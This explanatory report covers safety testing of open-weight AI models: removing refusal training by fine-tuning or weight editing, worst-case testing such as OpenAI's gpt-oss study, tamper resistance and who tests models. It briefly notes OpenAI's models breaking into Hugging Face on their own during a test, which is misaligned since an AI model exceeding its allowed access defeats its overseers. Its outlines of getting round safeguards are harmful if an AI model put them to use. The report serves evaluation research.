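# Safety testing of open-weight AI models and the public release of safety tests

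## What are open-weight models and safety evaluations?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run on their own machines and modify. A safety evaluation tests what harm a model could do or help with, how well its protections work, or how it tends to behave. A company that publishes a powerful model gives up most of its control over what people do with it, so testing before release is very important.

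A model's parameters, or weights, are numbers that training adjusts little by little until the model produces useful text. After training, they hold everything the model has learned. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion of them (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). They make an enormous file, which people can copy like any other.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, ranks AI models by how open they are. At the lowest level, the developer keeps the model in-house. The next levels give users access through an app, then through an API (a connection that lets other software send the model requests), then through an API that also allows fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. Models at all of these levels are closed. Models with downloadable weights, such as Meta's Llama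 4 and DeepSeek's R1, are more open, and models whose developers also release the training data and code are more open still. A fully open model includes all of these and has no restrictions on use.

Most models called "open source" are only open-weight, because their developers release the weights but not the training data or code. This limits research, since outsiders without the data cannot trace how a model learned what it did. The difference matters much less for misuse, because anyone with the weights can already run and modify the model.

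### One request, two routes

Suppose someone asks a model to write a program that breaks into a company's mail server. On a closed service, the request arrives through an account, and the developer's software handles every message. A classifier, a smaller model trained to sort text, may flag the request before the main model answers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says it may then add to Claude's existing instructions to steer the reply away from harm or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply. The developer has also trained the main model to refuse such requests. If it answers anyway, an output filter can still catch the answer. OpenAI says it may block the output, send the prompt to a safer or less capable model, or escalate the case to reviewers, some of them human.

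The last control applies to the user's account. Under its *Usage Policy*, Anthropic may warn a user or slow, suspend or end their access. Between July and December 2025, Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals from banned users and reversed about 1,700 bans.

Each of these layers can fail. Bengio and colleagues describe attackers who rephrase a request, or split it into harmless-looking pieces and ask for each in a separate conversation. One crowd-sourced exercise collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. But an attacker has to get past several layers at once, and the developer can watch the attempts and fix whatever failed.

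If the same person types the same request into a downloaded copy on a rented server, the developer has no account to ban. The developer's filters don't apply either, because they run on the developer's computers and aren't part of the download. A company that builds a product on the model can add its own filters, and many should, but the person who wants to break into the mail server won't add any.

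The safeguards that remain are those the developer built into the weights, and trained refusal is the weakest of them. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) calls refusal training "often easily reversible" for anyone holding the weights. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally declined a hacking task, the institute's testers repeated the request, and the model complied after a small number of repeats. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data accidentally weakened a model's safety training. The framework is useful here because one of the two organisations behind it, Z.ai, publishes open-weight models.

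A more robust approach is to filter harmful material out of the training data. Bengio and colleagues report that this is ten times more effective against malicious fine-tuning than defences added after training, though it may also remove some useful abilities. Moonshot tried something related in October 2026. According to Maier, the company measured how well its new Kimi K3.1 Pro could write working exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) and deliberately reduced that skill before releasing the weights. Removing a skill gives better protection than training the model to refuse, because an attacker has to teach the skill back, and testers have to find out how difficult that is.

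The practical difference between the two routes can be large. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so they have an interest in the result. However, it is consistent with UK AISI's experience with other open-weight models.

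The largest open-weight models take a lot of computing power and skill to run and fine-tune, which limits who can exploit them. Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk from these models comes mostly from well-resourced attackers.

### Why nobody can take a release back

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back afterwards. Tse and colleagues call such releases "one-directional". Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove a model, which Bengio and colleagues think deters many casual wrongdoers, but a determined person can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. Modified copies spread just as easily, so once one person removes the safeguards, everyone else can get a version without them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that risks spread "internationally and irreversibly once weights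 are released".

Flaws in open-weight models are also harder to fix after release. The developer of a closed model can fix a flaw on its own servers, and every user then has the fix. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch. Products built on the old version keep the flaw until their makers update them, and people who were exploiting the flaw have the most reason to keep the old version. The developer may not find out that the old version is still being used or exploited, because it can't see what happens on other people's machines.

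UK AISI also describes a benefit of this permanence. A hospital or laboratory that builds on downloaded weights has a model that no supplier can alter or withdraw, and it can keep its data on site. Some kinds of safety research also require access to the weights.

The timing of tests therefore matters far more for open-weight models than for closed ones. In September 2026, OpenAI found that its closed model GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in the company's risk policy. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company strengthened the protections against harmful cyber actions and released the model. A developer that got the same result for a model whose weights it planned to publish would have to either change the weights or withhold them, and decide which before release day.

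### What a safety evaluation measures

People use the term for three rather different kinds of test.

A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model can do something harmful. A harmless example would be to give the model a paragraph written in a simple substitution cipher and check whether it recovers the original. Real cyber evaluations include much harder cryptography tasks.

A *safeguard evaluation* measures how hard it is to get past a model's protections. For example, a tester could instruct a model never to reveal the password "marmalade" and then spend an hour trying to extract it by asking in Morse code, in Swahili, or for one letter at a time. The score might be the share of attempts that succeed.

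A *behaviour evaluation* tests what a model tends to do when nobody is attacking it. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a user asks what the model thinks of their haiku about a giraffe, which has six syllables in its last line instead of the required five. A model that praises the poem without mentioning the mistake is showing sycophancy, the habit of pleasing users at the expense of telling them the truth.

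A test of what a model is capable of can easily be misread as a test of how it will behave. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how UK AISI tested two OpenAI models on a hard simulated network with their cyber safeguards disabled. Both models broke in on every completed run, but UK AISI warns that this capability result does not reflect what the public versions would do. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3's capability and behavior separately. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model succeeded at multistage attacks in one evaluation and violated its instructions in another.

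For an open-weight model, the three results also differ in how long they stay accurate. Safeguard and behaviour scores describe the model as released, but any user can then change its weights. A capability score stays accurate for longer, but fine-tuning can raise it. Worst-case testing therefore measures what a model can do after a capable adversary has modified it.

### What is in an evaluation suite

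An evaluation suite is a set of tests packaged so that someone else can run them. It includes tasks, an environment in which the model works on them, a scorer that turns the model's output into a result, and usually reference answers for the scorer to check against. In the cipher example, the task is the scrambled paragraph, the reference answer is the original text, and the environment could be just a text box.

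UK AISI's cyber tests are an example of a serious safety evaluation. For its July comparison, the institute used 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. A technically minded non-expert could typically solve the 18 easiest, while the 8 hardest call for ten or more years of experience. Each model had five attempts per task and a limit on how much text it could process per attempt. The institute also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with weaknesses for the model to find. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Models are scored on how many steps they complete. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average and Kimi K3 step 17, according to figures published by NIST, the US standards agency.

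The ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a high score overstates how well the model would do against a well-defended company. A low score is ambiguous. UK AISI points out that a model may stall because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long task.

### Who publishes the leading models, and how far behind they are

As of late 2026, the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and released its weights in November. Moonshot reports on its Kimi blog that the model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical programming work, compared with 66.4% for Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5. Other Chinese open-weight models include Z.ai's (also known as Zhipu AI) GLM series, DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Alibaba's Qwen models. Among American companies, Meta has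 released the weights of its Llama models, and OpenAI released those of its two gpt-oss models in August 2025.

UK AISI estimates how far open-weight models trail the closed frontier by finding the closed model that performs about as well and counting the months between the two release dates. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on the short tasks but only Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on the ranges, so the institute estimated a gap of four to seven months. Its internal tests had shown a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

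The research group Epoch AI collects its own estimates on its *Open-weight models* page. Some use a general index that combines many benchmarks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) gives the latest cyber figure, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open-weight model.

| Estimate by | Period | Ability measured | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Models of January–September 2025 | Cyber | 6–10 months |
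| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | January–May 2026 | General | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

The cyber figures for 2026 overlap even though the two groups used different tests, which is reassuring. UK AISI thinks its setup slightly underestimates the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get their best performance. It also considers its results on cyber ranges weaker evidence than its results on short tasks, because it has fewer ranges.

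Open-weight models can become more dangerous even if their lag behind closed models stays the same. In spring 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that UK AISI had ever recorded. In July, the institute could not say whether open-weight models would follow, but by December they had. UK AISI reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Moonshot's model equals a closed model from June 2026 on three new and better-defended cyber ranges, and that the gap has "broadly held".

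UK AISI treats the lag as preparation time, a few months in which defenders can use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before similar abilities circulate without safeguards. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, is less alarmed, and argues in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) that GLM-5.3 had already reached the level that caused such alarm in April, yet there was little public sign of disaster more than a month after its release. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures followed in October. Lambert largely stands by the argument but admits being nervous about it, and a month or two of experience is weak evidence either way.

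### Publishing a model and publishing a test

Publishing a model's weights is separate from publishing the tests used to evaluate it. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but one of the scores it advertises, 61.2% on long programming jobs, comes from an internal benchmark. Outsiders can run the model on any test they have, but they can't check that score. A closed developer could also release its tests while keeping its model's weights private.

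A published test is as hard to withdraw as a published model, but it carries different risks. Its questions and answers can end up in the training data of later models, which then score well without having the skill being tested. Researchers call this contamination. If the tasks concern something dangerous, the reference answers may also give malicious readers the information they want. A test suite is easier to release in part than a model, because its makers can publish the scorer and a few sample tasks while withholding the answers.

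## How do you test a model that anyone can modify?

Developers usually test an open-weight model in the form they plan to release, with its refusal training in place. This gives only a lower bound on the danger. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored zero on a set of long questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer them. Human experts score about 20%. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model beat the experts after OpenAI trained a private copy to stop refusing and to get better at biology.

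Testing a model only as shipped misses capabilities hidden by its refusals and capabilities that someone could add with more training or better tools. In worst-case testing, the tester modifies a copy of the model as an attacker would, then runs dangerous-capability evaluations on it. The result is still a lower bound on the danger after release, since a real attacker may do better than the tester, but it is a much closer estimate than testing the unmodified model gives.

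### OpenAI's attack on its own model

The gpt-oss study is an unusually detailed public example of worst-case testing. OpenAI researchers wrote it, and the results contributed to the company's decision to publish the weights. The model has about 117 billion parameters and runs on a single data-centre chip, so many people could run a modified copy.

The study starts from a threat model, a description of the attacker the testers have in mind. This attacker knows machine learning well, has good training software, can collect specialised data and can spend millions of dollars on computing time. They can't build a model of this quality from scratch, but they can train an existing one a good deal further.

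OpenAI first removed the refusals by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its scores on general benchmarks. OpenAI then used the training system for its own reasoning models to try to make one version as skilled as possible at biology and another at hacking. It did not do the same for AI self-improvement, the third risk in its safety policy, because it thought the model was far from dangerous there. Wallace and colleagues published only an outline of the methods, and OpenAI kept the modified copies private.

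For the biology version, OpenAI improved the model's web research and trained it on expert material. OpenAI also had the model practice finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, the task on which early versions trailed human experts the most. The results on the four main biology tests come from the study and from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Test | What it covers | Expert score | Modified gpt-oss |
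|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above experts |
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on know-how that rarely appears in print | 63% (strong individual), 80% (experts' most common answers) | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA | 108 questions on errors in published lab procedures | 42% (median), 54% (higher baseline) | Below both |
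| TroubleshootingBench | 52 questions on errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% (strong individual) | Below experts |

The modified model had good written knowledge but was poor at working out why an experiment had failed, even after the extra training. This matters because a novice in a laboratory would probably need a lot of help with such failures.

OpenAI mainly compared the modified gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had already rated below "High", the level at which its policy calls for strong safeguards. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat. Wallace and colleagues found that the modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on Tacit Knowledge and scored lower on the other three tests. According to the model card, however, o3 did best on Tacit Knowledge too. The study's results are for a near-final version of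 gpt-oss and the card's are for the released one, which may explain the difference. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four further tests. On average, the modified model did about as well as o3 on these, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's open-weight R1 with web browsing.

The modified gpt-oss was generally the strongest open-weight model in biology, but on most tests R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 or Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking came close. OpenAI didn't fine-tune these rivals, so the comparison understates what an attacker could get out of them and, if anything, overstates how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to them.

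The hacking version gained much less. OpenAI trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are puzzles where the solver breaks into deliberately weak software to find a hidden piece of text. On professional-level challenges that it had not trained on, the model improved slightly, by less than the margin of error, and finished 3 points behind o3. On five simulated networks, every model scored 0% without hints. (The study reports some success with hints, while the model card reports none.)

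Wallace and colleagues give several reasons for the small gain. The original model never refused the hacking tasks, so removing refusals didn't help. Web browsing barely helped because the model didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts and found something useful in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach too early. The researchers also tried other training methods and let the model choose among several possible next moves, but none of these changes added more than four points.

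They then estimated that an attacker would need about 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching a downloaded program for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live network would risk setting off alarms long before the 367th.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach "High" in either biology or cybersecurity, even after this training.

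The testing method has held up much better than the capability results, which newer models have surpassed, especially in hacking. In 2025, no model finished any of OpenAI's simulated networks unaided. A year later, Kimi K3 was getting more than halfway through UK AISI's 32-step attack on average. The networks differ, so the scores are not directly comparable, but models have clearly become better at hacking. The finding that extra hacking practice adds little may not hold for current models. The 2025 model struggled to manage long tasks, and a model that can manage them may gain more from specialised training.

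### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to review its methods. The reviewers did not repeat the experiments. OpenAI explains in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that few organisations outside the major AI labs have the infrastructure and expertise to do so.

The reviewers received an early draft of the study, details of the training data and results from a trial run on a different model, o4-mini. They also had an hour to question the study's authors. METR (2025) describes the review's scope as "intentionally narrow". OpenAI would consider only suggestions that it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea.

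The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI says it acted on 11. METR made 17 of the 22. OpenAI counts nine of those as adopted, while METR's table lists eight. In two substantial changes, OpenAI added the extra practice at finding laboratory errors in response to a METR request, and replaced a version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated the models' performance.

METR's main remaining complaint is about the "High" threshold. The older o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA, so whether a model reached "High" seemed to depend heavily on that one test. METR asked what results would put a model at "High". OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" but did not share them, explain the reasons for them or say how it had registered them.

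METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication. METR says its conclusions did not change, but OpenAI had it remove a reference, in its discussion of the missing criteria, to differences between the draft and the published study. The review is therefore decent evidence that OpenAI attacked its model competently, but weaker evidence that the model was below "High", because nobody outside OpenAI could see the threshold.

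### How the danger grows with model size

Few developers can repeat what OpenAI did. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, by Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI (2025), describes a cheaper test that anyone can download. It measures a model's "effective dangerous capabilities" before and after its safeguards are removed. The researchers call the difference the safety gap.

Ideally, they would ask the model realistic, dangerous questions and have experts mark the answers. No such test existed, and publishing one could help attackers. The toolkit therefore measures knowledge and willingness separately. For knowledge, it uses nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which cover biology, chemistry and hacking but are harmless in themselves. For willingness, it uses 1,111 openly harmful requests, published without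 answers, and another AI model judges whether the tested model complied. The estimate multiplies the two:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

Dombrowski and colleagues applied this to Meta's Llama-3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and to Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion. The smallest Llama model answered about 55% of the biology questions correctly, and the largest about 85%. Removing the safeguards hardly changed these scores, but it raised compliance with harmful requests from typically under 5% to up to 95%.

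A rough calculation from these figures shows why size matters. With safeguards, at 5% compliance, the smallest model scores 0.55 × 0.05, or about 0.03, and the largest scores 0.85 × 0.05, or about 0.04, so they look equally safe. Without safeguards, at 95% compliance, the smallest scores about 0.52 and the largest about 0.81. The gap between the safeguarded and unsafeguarded versions grows from about 0.49 for the smallest model to 0.77 for the largest, and anyone who tested only the shipped models would miss it. The Qwen models showed the same pattern.

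The measure is crude, though. A model that guessed at random among four options would get about a quarter of the questions right, so with 95% compliance it would score about 0.24. A high score on harmless multiple-choice questions also doesn't show that a model could guide someone through a real project. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their formula may overstate the danger. Both model families are now old, and neither had safeguards designed to survive tampering.

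The results also depend on how the tester removes the safeguards. Fine-tuning lowered the quality of the models' answers to ordinary trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. A technique that edits the weights without training caused almost no loss. A tester who tried only fine-tuning could wrongly conclude that an attacker has to accept a noticeably worse model.

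### How long tamper-resistant safeguards last

Some developers try to build safeguards that survive modification. Researchers often measure this tamper resistance by how many training steps an attacker needs to restore a dangerous skill. Each step is one small adjustment of the model's weights.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on two main approaches. One is to train the finished model to forget dangerous material or to resist relearning it. Inventors of such methods often report that their methods withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but when other researchers attack them, even the best last only several hundred. Methods that last longer also tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. The gap between the inventors' results and those of other researchers is a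 good reason for people other than the developers to test safeguards too.

The other approach is to filter dangerous material out of the training data. Casper and colleagues cite work in which this protection lasted for thousands of steps and the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model. The filter also removed many harmless documents. Some of the group helped write the filtering study, so they aren't entirely independent judges of it.

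Filtering has worked less well elsewhere. For gpt-oss, OpenAI removed hazardous material and roughly halved the amount of biology in several training datasets. Wallace and colleagues then compared the model with o4-mini, which has similar general ability but whose biology data was not reduced in the same way. With refusals removed from both, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict, so cutting the data had made no visible difference.

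BioRiskEval tests AI models that work with DNA and proteins instead of ordinary language. It measures how well a model represents the structure of viral genomes, predicts the effects of mutations and predicts how deadly a virus is. The AI company Scale, which developed it with SecureBio and others, describes tests of Evo 2, an open-weight model whose developers had excluded data on viruses that infect humans. The researchers further trained a version of Evo 2 with 7 billion parameters on related viruses, and it generalised to viruses that infect humans after 50 steps, which took less than an hour on one chip.

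They also examined the original model's internal activity, without further training. Information from that activity predicted the dangerous traits about as well as it did in models with no filtering. Some of the knowledge had evidently remained despite the filtering, perhaps because related viruses share so much biology.

An attacker could quickly undo Evo 2's filter, but would recover a rather weak ability. The model's predictions of what mutations do had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the real effects, where 1 is perfect. Scale considers this far too unreliable for malicious use. A better model with the same kind of filter would be more worrying.

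Casper and colleagues suggest that filtering training data may give lasting protection when it removes a whole field of science, but not when it removes only a narrow topic or examples of toxic language. This fits the Evo 2 result, since that model's training data still included close relatives of the missing viruses. The pattern also suggests that filtering will be hard to use against hacking, because attacking software and defending it require much of the same knowledge.

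A model whose training data was well filtered can still look up the missing information. In one experiment that Casper and colleagues describe, a model with no knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when someone supplied a relevant textbook or scientific paper. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can connect it to search tools that find such material.

Step counts can make a safeguard sound stronger than it is. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training data may be harder for an attacker, but nobody knows how much of an obstacle that is. For a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose developer deliberately weakened its ability to write exploits, the important test is therefore to measure how much money, data and expertise it would take to restore that ability.

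### Marginal risk and how it adds up

A developer that has measured the worst case still has to decide how much danger is too much. A common approach is to consider marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond that already posed by existing models and tools. OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight for gpt-oss than for its earlier releases because it could do little to intervene once the weights were public.

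A good argument for this approach is that withholding a new model gives little protection and denies people its benefits if an equally capable model is already available to download. But the comparison depends on how accurately the older models are measured, and its result can change when other companies release models. While OpenAI was testing gpt-oss, rival companies released Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and OpenAI added them to its comparison. Their strength helped OpenAI conclude that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the biological abilities of open-weight models.

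Small increases can also add up. Suppose the most dangerous open-weight model scores 40 on a hazard scale from 0 to 100. Every developer publishes a model only if it scores no more than 3 points above the most dangerous one already available. Five companies then release models one after another.

| Release | Hazard score | Rise over the previous release | Total rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 42 | 2 | 2 |
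| Second | 44 | 2 | 4 |
| Third | 46 | 2 | 6 |
| Fourth | 48 | 2 | 8 |
| Fifth | 50 | 2 | 10 |

Every release complies with its company's own rule, yet the hazard has risen by 10 points. If experts believed that serious danger began at 45, the third release would have crossed that threshold without any company having to stop.

Measurement error makes this worse. Wallace and colleagues report that some of their tests had margins of error several points wide, so a 2-point rise could easily go undetected. They warn that a series of open-weight releases could reach a high level of risk "even without any clear step change improvements", and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

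In the example, a fixed limit of 45 would have stopped the third release. But it would have protected people only if all five companies had respected it, since any one of them could have ignored it and published a model scoring 50. Developers therefore need to measure both marginal risk, to judge what withholding one model would achieve, and absolute risk, to see how dangerous the available models have become overall.

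### What worst-case testing can miss

The result of a worst-case test depends on the attacker that the testers imagine. OpenAI left out anyone who could train a comparable model from scratch, such as some governments and large companies. METR notes another case that OpenAI's threat model did not cover. A biology start-up might retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate research and publish the result, and a much less capable attacker could then start from that version.

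OpenAI may have underestimated even the attacker it imagined, because its tests left out several things that such an attacker could do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their hacking dataset was fairly small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They used simple tools, although earlier research had found that more elaborate software, which helps a model keep track of a task or divide up the work, can improve results. They also did not try putting back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

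Testers also can't try every kind of modification. Casper and colleagues note that most research on tampering has focused on fine-tuning, although people can also merge models, compress them or remove parts of them. Even within a single method, small choices can determine whether a safeguard holds. An attack may fail because the safeguard is strong or because the tester chose the wrong settings.

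Test results can also go out of date, because the tools used with a model improve even though its published weights stay the same. Next year, an attacker may be able to combine an old model with better search software, cheaper computing power or a fine-tuning method that didn't exist when the developer ran its tests. The developer can repeat the tests, but if the results get worse, it can do little more than warn people.

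Properly imitating OpenAI's attacker would also take similar resources, and a small company or university group rarely has millions of dollars to spend on attacking its own model. This may be partly why worst-case tests have been rare. Casper and colleagues looked at the documentation for ten of the most-downloaded families of open-weight language models released in 2025, and only gpt-oss came with a report of tests under tampering. Other developers may have run such tests without publishing them.

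The Safety Gap Toolkit makes this testing much cheaper. It can remove the safeguards from models of up to about 300 billion parameters using eight high-end chips. That covers most models a small developer is likely to produce, though the results are much rougher than those of OpenAI's study. The largest open-weight models, such as Kimi K3, exceed the toolkit's limit. Kimi K3 is more than nine times too large, so independent testers would need far more computing power to examine it in the same way.

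## Who tests open-weight models, and what have they found?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can test the model without asking permission. Developers, government institutes, independent evaluators and academics do most of this testing. According to their 2026 results, the best open-weight models are several months behind the best closed ones at hacking, and rarely refuse to help with an attack if the request doesn't sound malicious. Most of the outside results came out after the weights did, and the US government did not test versions with the safeguards removed.

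### What public weights give a tester

An outsider who wants to test a closed model depends on the access the developer grants. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides this access into three levels. With black-box access, a tester can only send prompts and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's inner workings, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. White-box access lets the tester see everything inside the model and fine-tune it.

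Outside testers of closed models often get only brief, black-box access. UK AISI and Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some testers now get days instead of weeks. They often share a single connection to the model, with capped usage.

A cap like this can cause testers to miss a real danger. Suppose a model succeeds at a harmful task once in every 50 attempts on average. A tester limited to 20 attempts has about a two in three chance of seeing no successes. With 200 attempts, that chance falls below 2%.

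Closed developers also grant access voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers therefore "have to stay on their good side".

Testers who download a model's weights do not face these limits. They have white-box access, can make as many attempts as their hardware allows and need nobody's approval to publish. Other groups can also repeat the test years later on exactly the same model.

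Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, examined 258 papers whose research required access to weights and 137 that used closed models. They found eight broad ways of using a model in research. Five were possible only with the weights, and two more, fine-tuning and examining a model's internals, mostly required them. The eighth, prompting, was almost all that researchers did with closed models.

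Worst-case safety testing usually requires fine-tuning the model. Examining a model's internals can also reveal dangerous knowledge that doesn't appear in its answers.

### What the weights leave out

A tester who downloads a model usually gets no training data and no record of the developer's internal tests. They can't check whether the training data included their test questions. They may also spend weeks rediscovering a problem the developer already knew about, or miss one the developer could have pointed out.

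An open-weight release gives outsiders the deepest access to the model but very little information about it. Charnock and colleagues propose three standards for outside testing in which access and information increase together, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. An ordinary open-weight release doesn't fit any of them. It also gives outsiders no time to test the model before release, unless the developer arranges that separately.

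Testers also need enough hardware. Willison (2026) reports in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* that the model has 753 billion parameters and takes up 1.51 terabytes. Just holding it in memory would take eleven of Nvidia's H200 data-centre chips, which have 141 gigabytes each. A compressed version would need about half as many. Most of the models in the papers that Miller and colleagues studied had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, less than a tenth of GLM-5.2's size. Academics may therefore do most of their research on much smaller models, even when the weights of the leading models are available to them.

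Testers can avoid the hardware problem by paying a hosting company to run the model, though they lose much of the white-box access. Hosted testing can be cheap. UK AISI estimates that one long attempt at its 32-step simulated attack costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, compared with $85 for Claude Opus 4.6.

Making a good test can cost far more than running one. The evaluation company EquiStamp told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, built around serious, undisclosed security flaws. EquiStamp would have had to pay $50,000 to $100,000 for information about each flaw, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

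Testers also need to keep the model contained. During one of OpenAI's safety tests, its models broke into the hosting site Hugging Face on their own. Anyone who tests a downloaded model's hacking ability has to build a sealed environment themselves.

| Testers | Access | Computing power | What they do best | Usual timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Weights, training data and internal results | Enough to train the model | Getting the best performance from their own model | Before release |
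| Government institutes | Public weights, and some closed models with certain safeguards switched off | Rented data-centre chips | Private tests and comparisons with closed models | Mostly weeks after release |
| Independent evaluators | Public weights or a hosted copy | Varies, with cost a common limit | Specialised questions, such as one type of attack | Mostly after release |
| Academics | Public weights | Often enough only for smaller models | New methods, new benchmarks and study of model internals | After release |

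Developers are in the best position to test their models, since only they can test with full information while they can still decide not to publish. Few of them seem to use this advantage well. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, published by the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed how developers evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. They argue that existing practices were largely designed for closed models and miss the distinct risks of open-weight ones. To address this, they propose four "proportional evaluation" criteria, labelled PE1 to PE4.

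Only one of the 37 families met all four criteria, and most met none. Some developers may have run tests that they never disclosed, which a review by outsiders would miss. An earlier check of ten popular model families had a similar result, with only gpt-oss coming with a report of tests under tampering, though Stephen Casper co-wrote both reviews.

### What CAISI found about DeepSeek V4 Pro

When developers publish little about safety, government institutes often provide the most detailed results. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has tested a series of Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026.

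CAISI (2026) concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best US models. DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of only two months. The table shows some of CAISI's scores, as percentages of tasks solved.

| Benchmark | Available to the public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | Yes | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | Yes | 74 | 79 | 81 |
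| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | Yes | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 44 | 60 | 78 |

V4 Pro nearly kept up on the first two tests, which are popular and public. It fell well behind on PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private. Contamination could explain part of that gap, but not all of it, because V4 Pro also did badly on the public hacking puzzles. DeepSeek may have chosen to report the tests on which its model did well. CAISI guarded against such selection by choosing its tests before seeing the results.

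CAISI turns many scores into one estimate with a method from school testing called item response theory. It treats the models as students and the tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

If the model's ability equals the task's difficulty, its chance of success is 50%, and that chance rises towards 100% as its ability increases. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then puts the abilities on a scale where 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of success.

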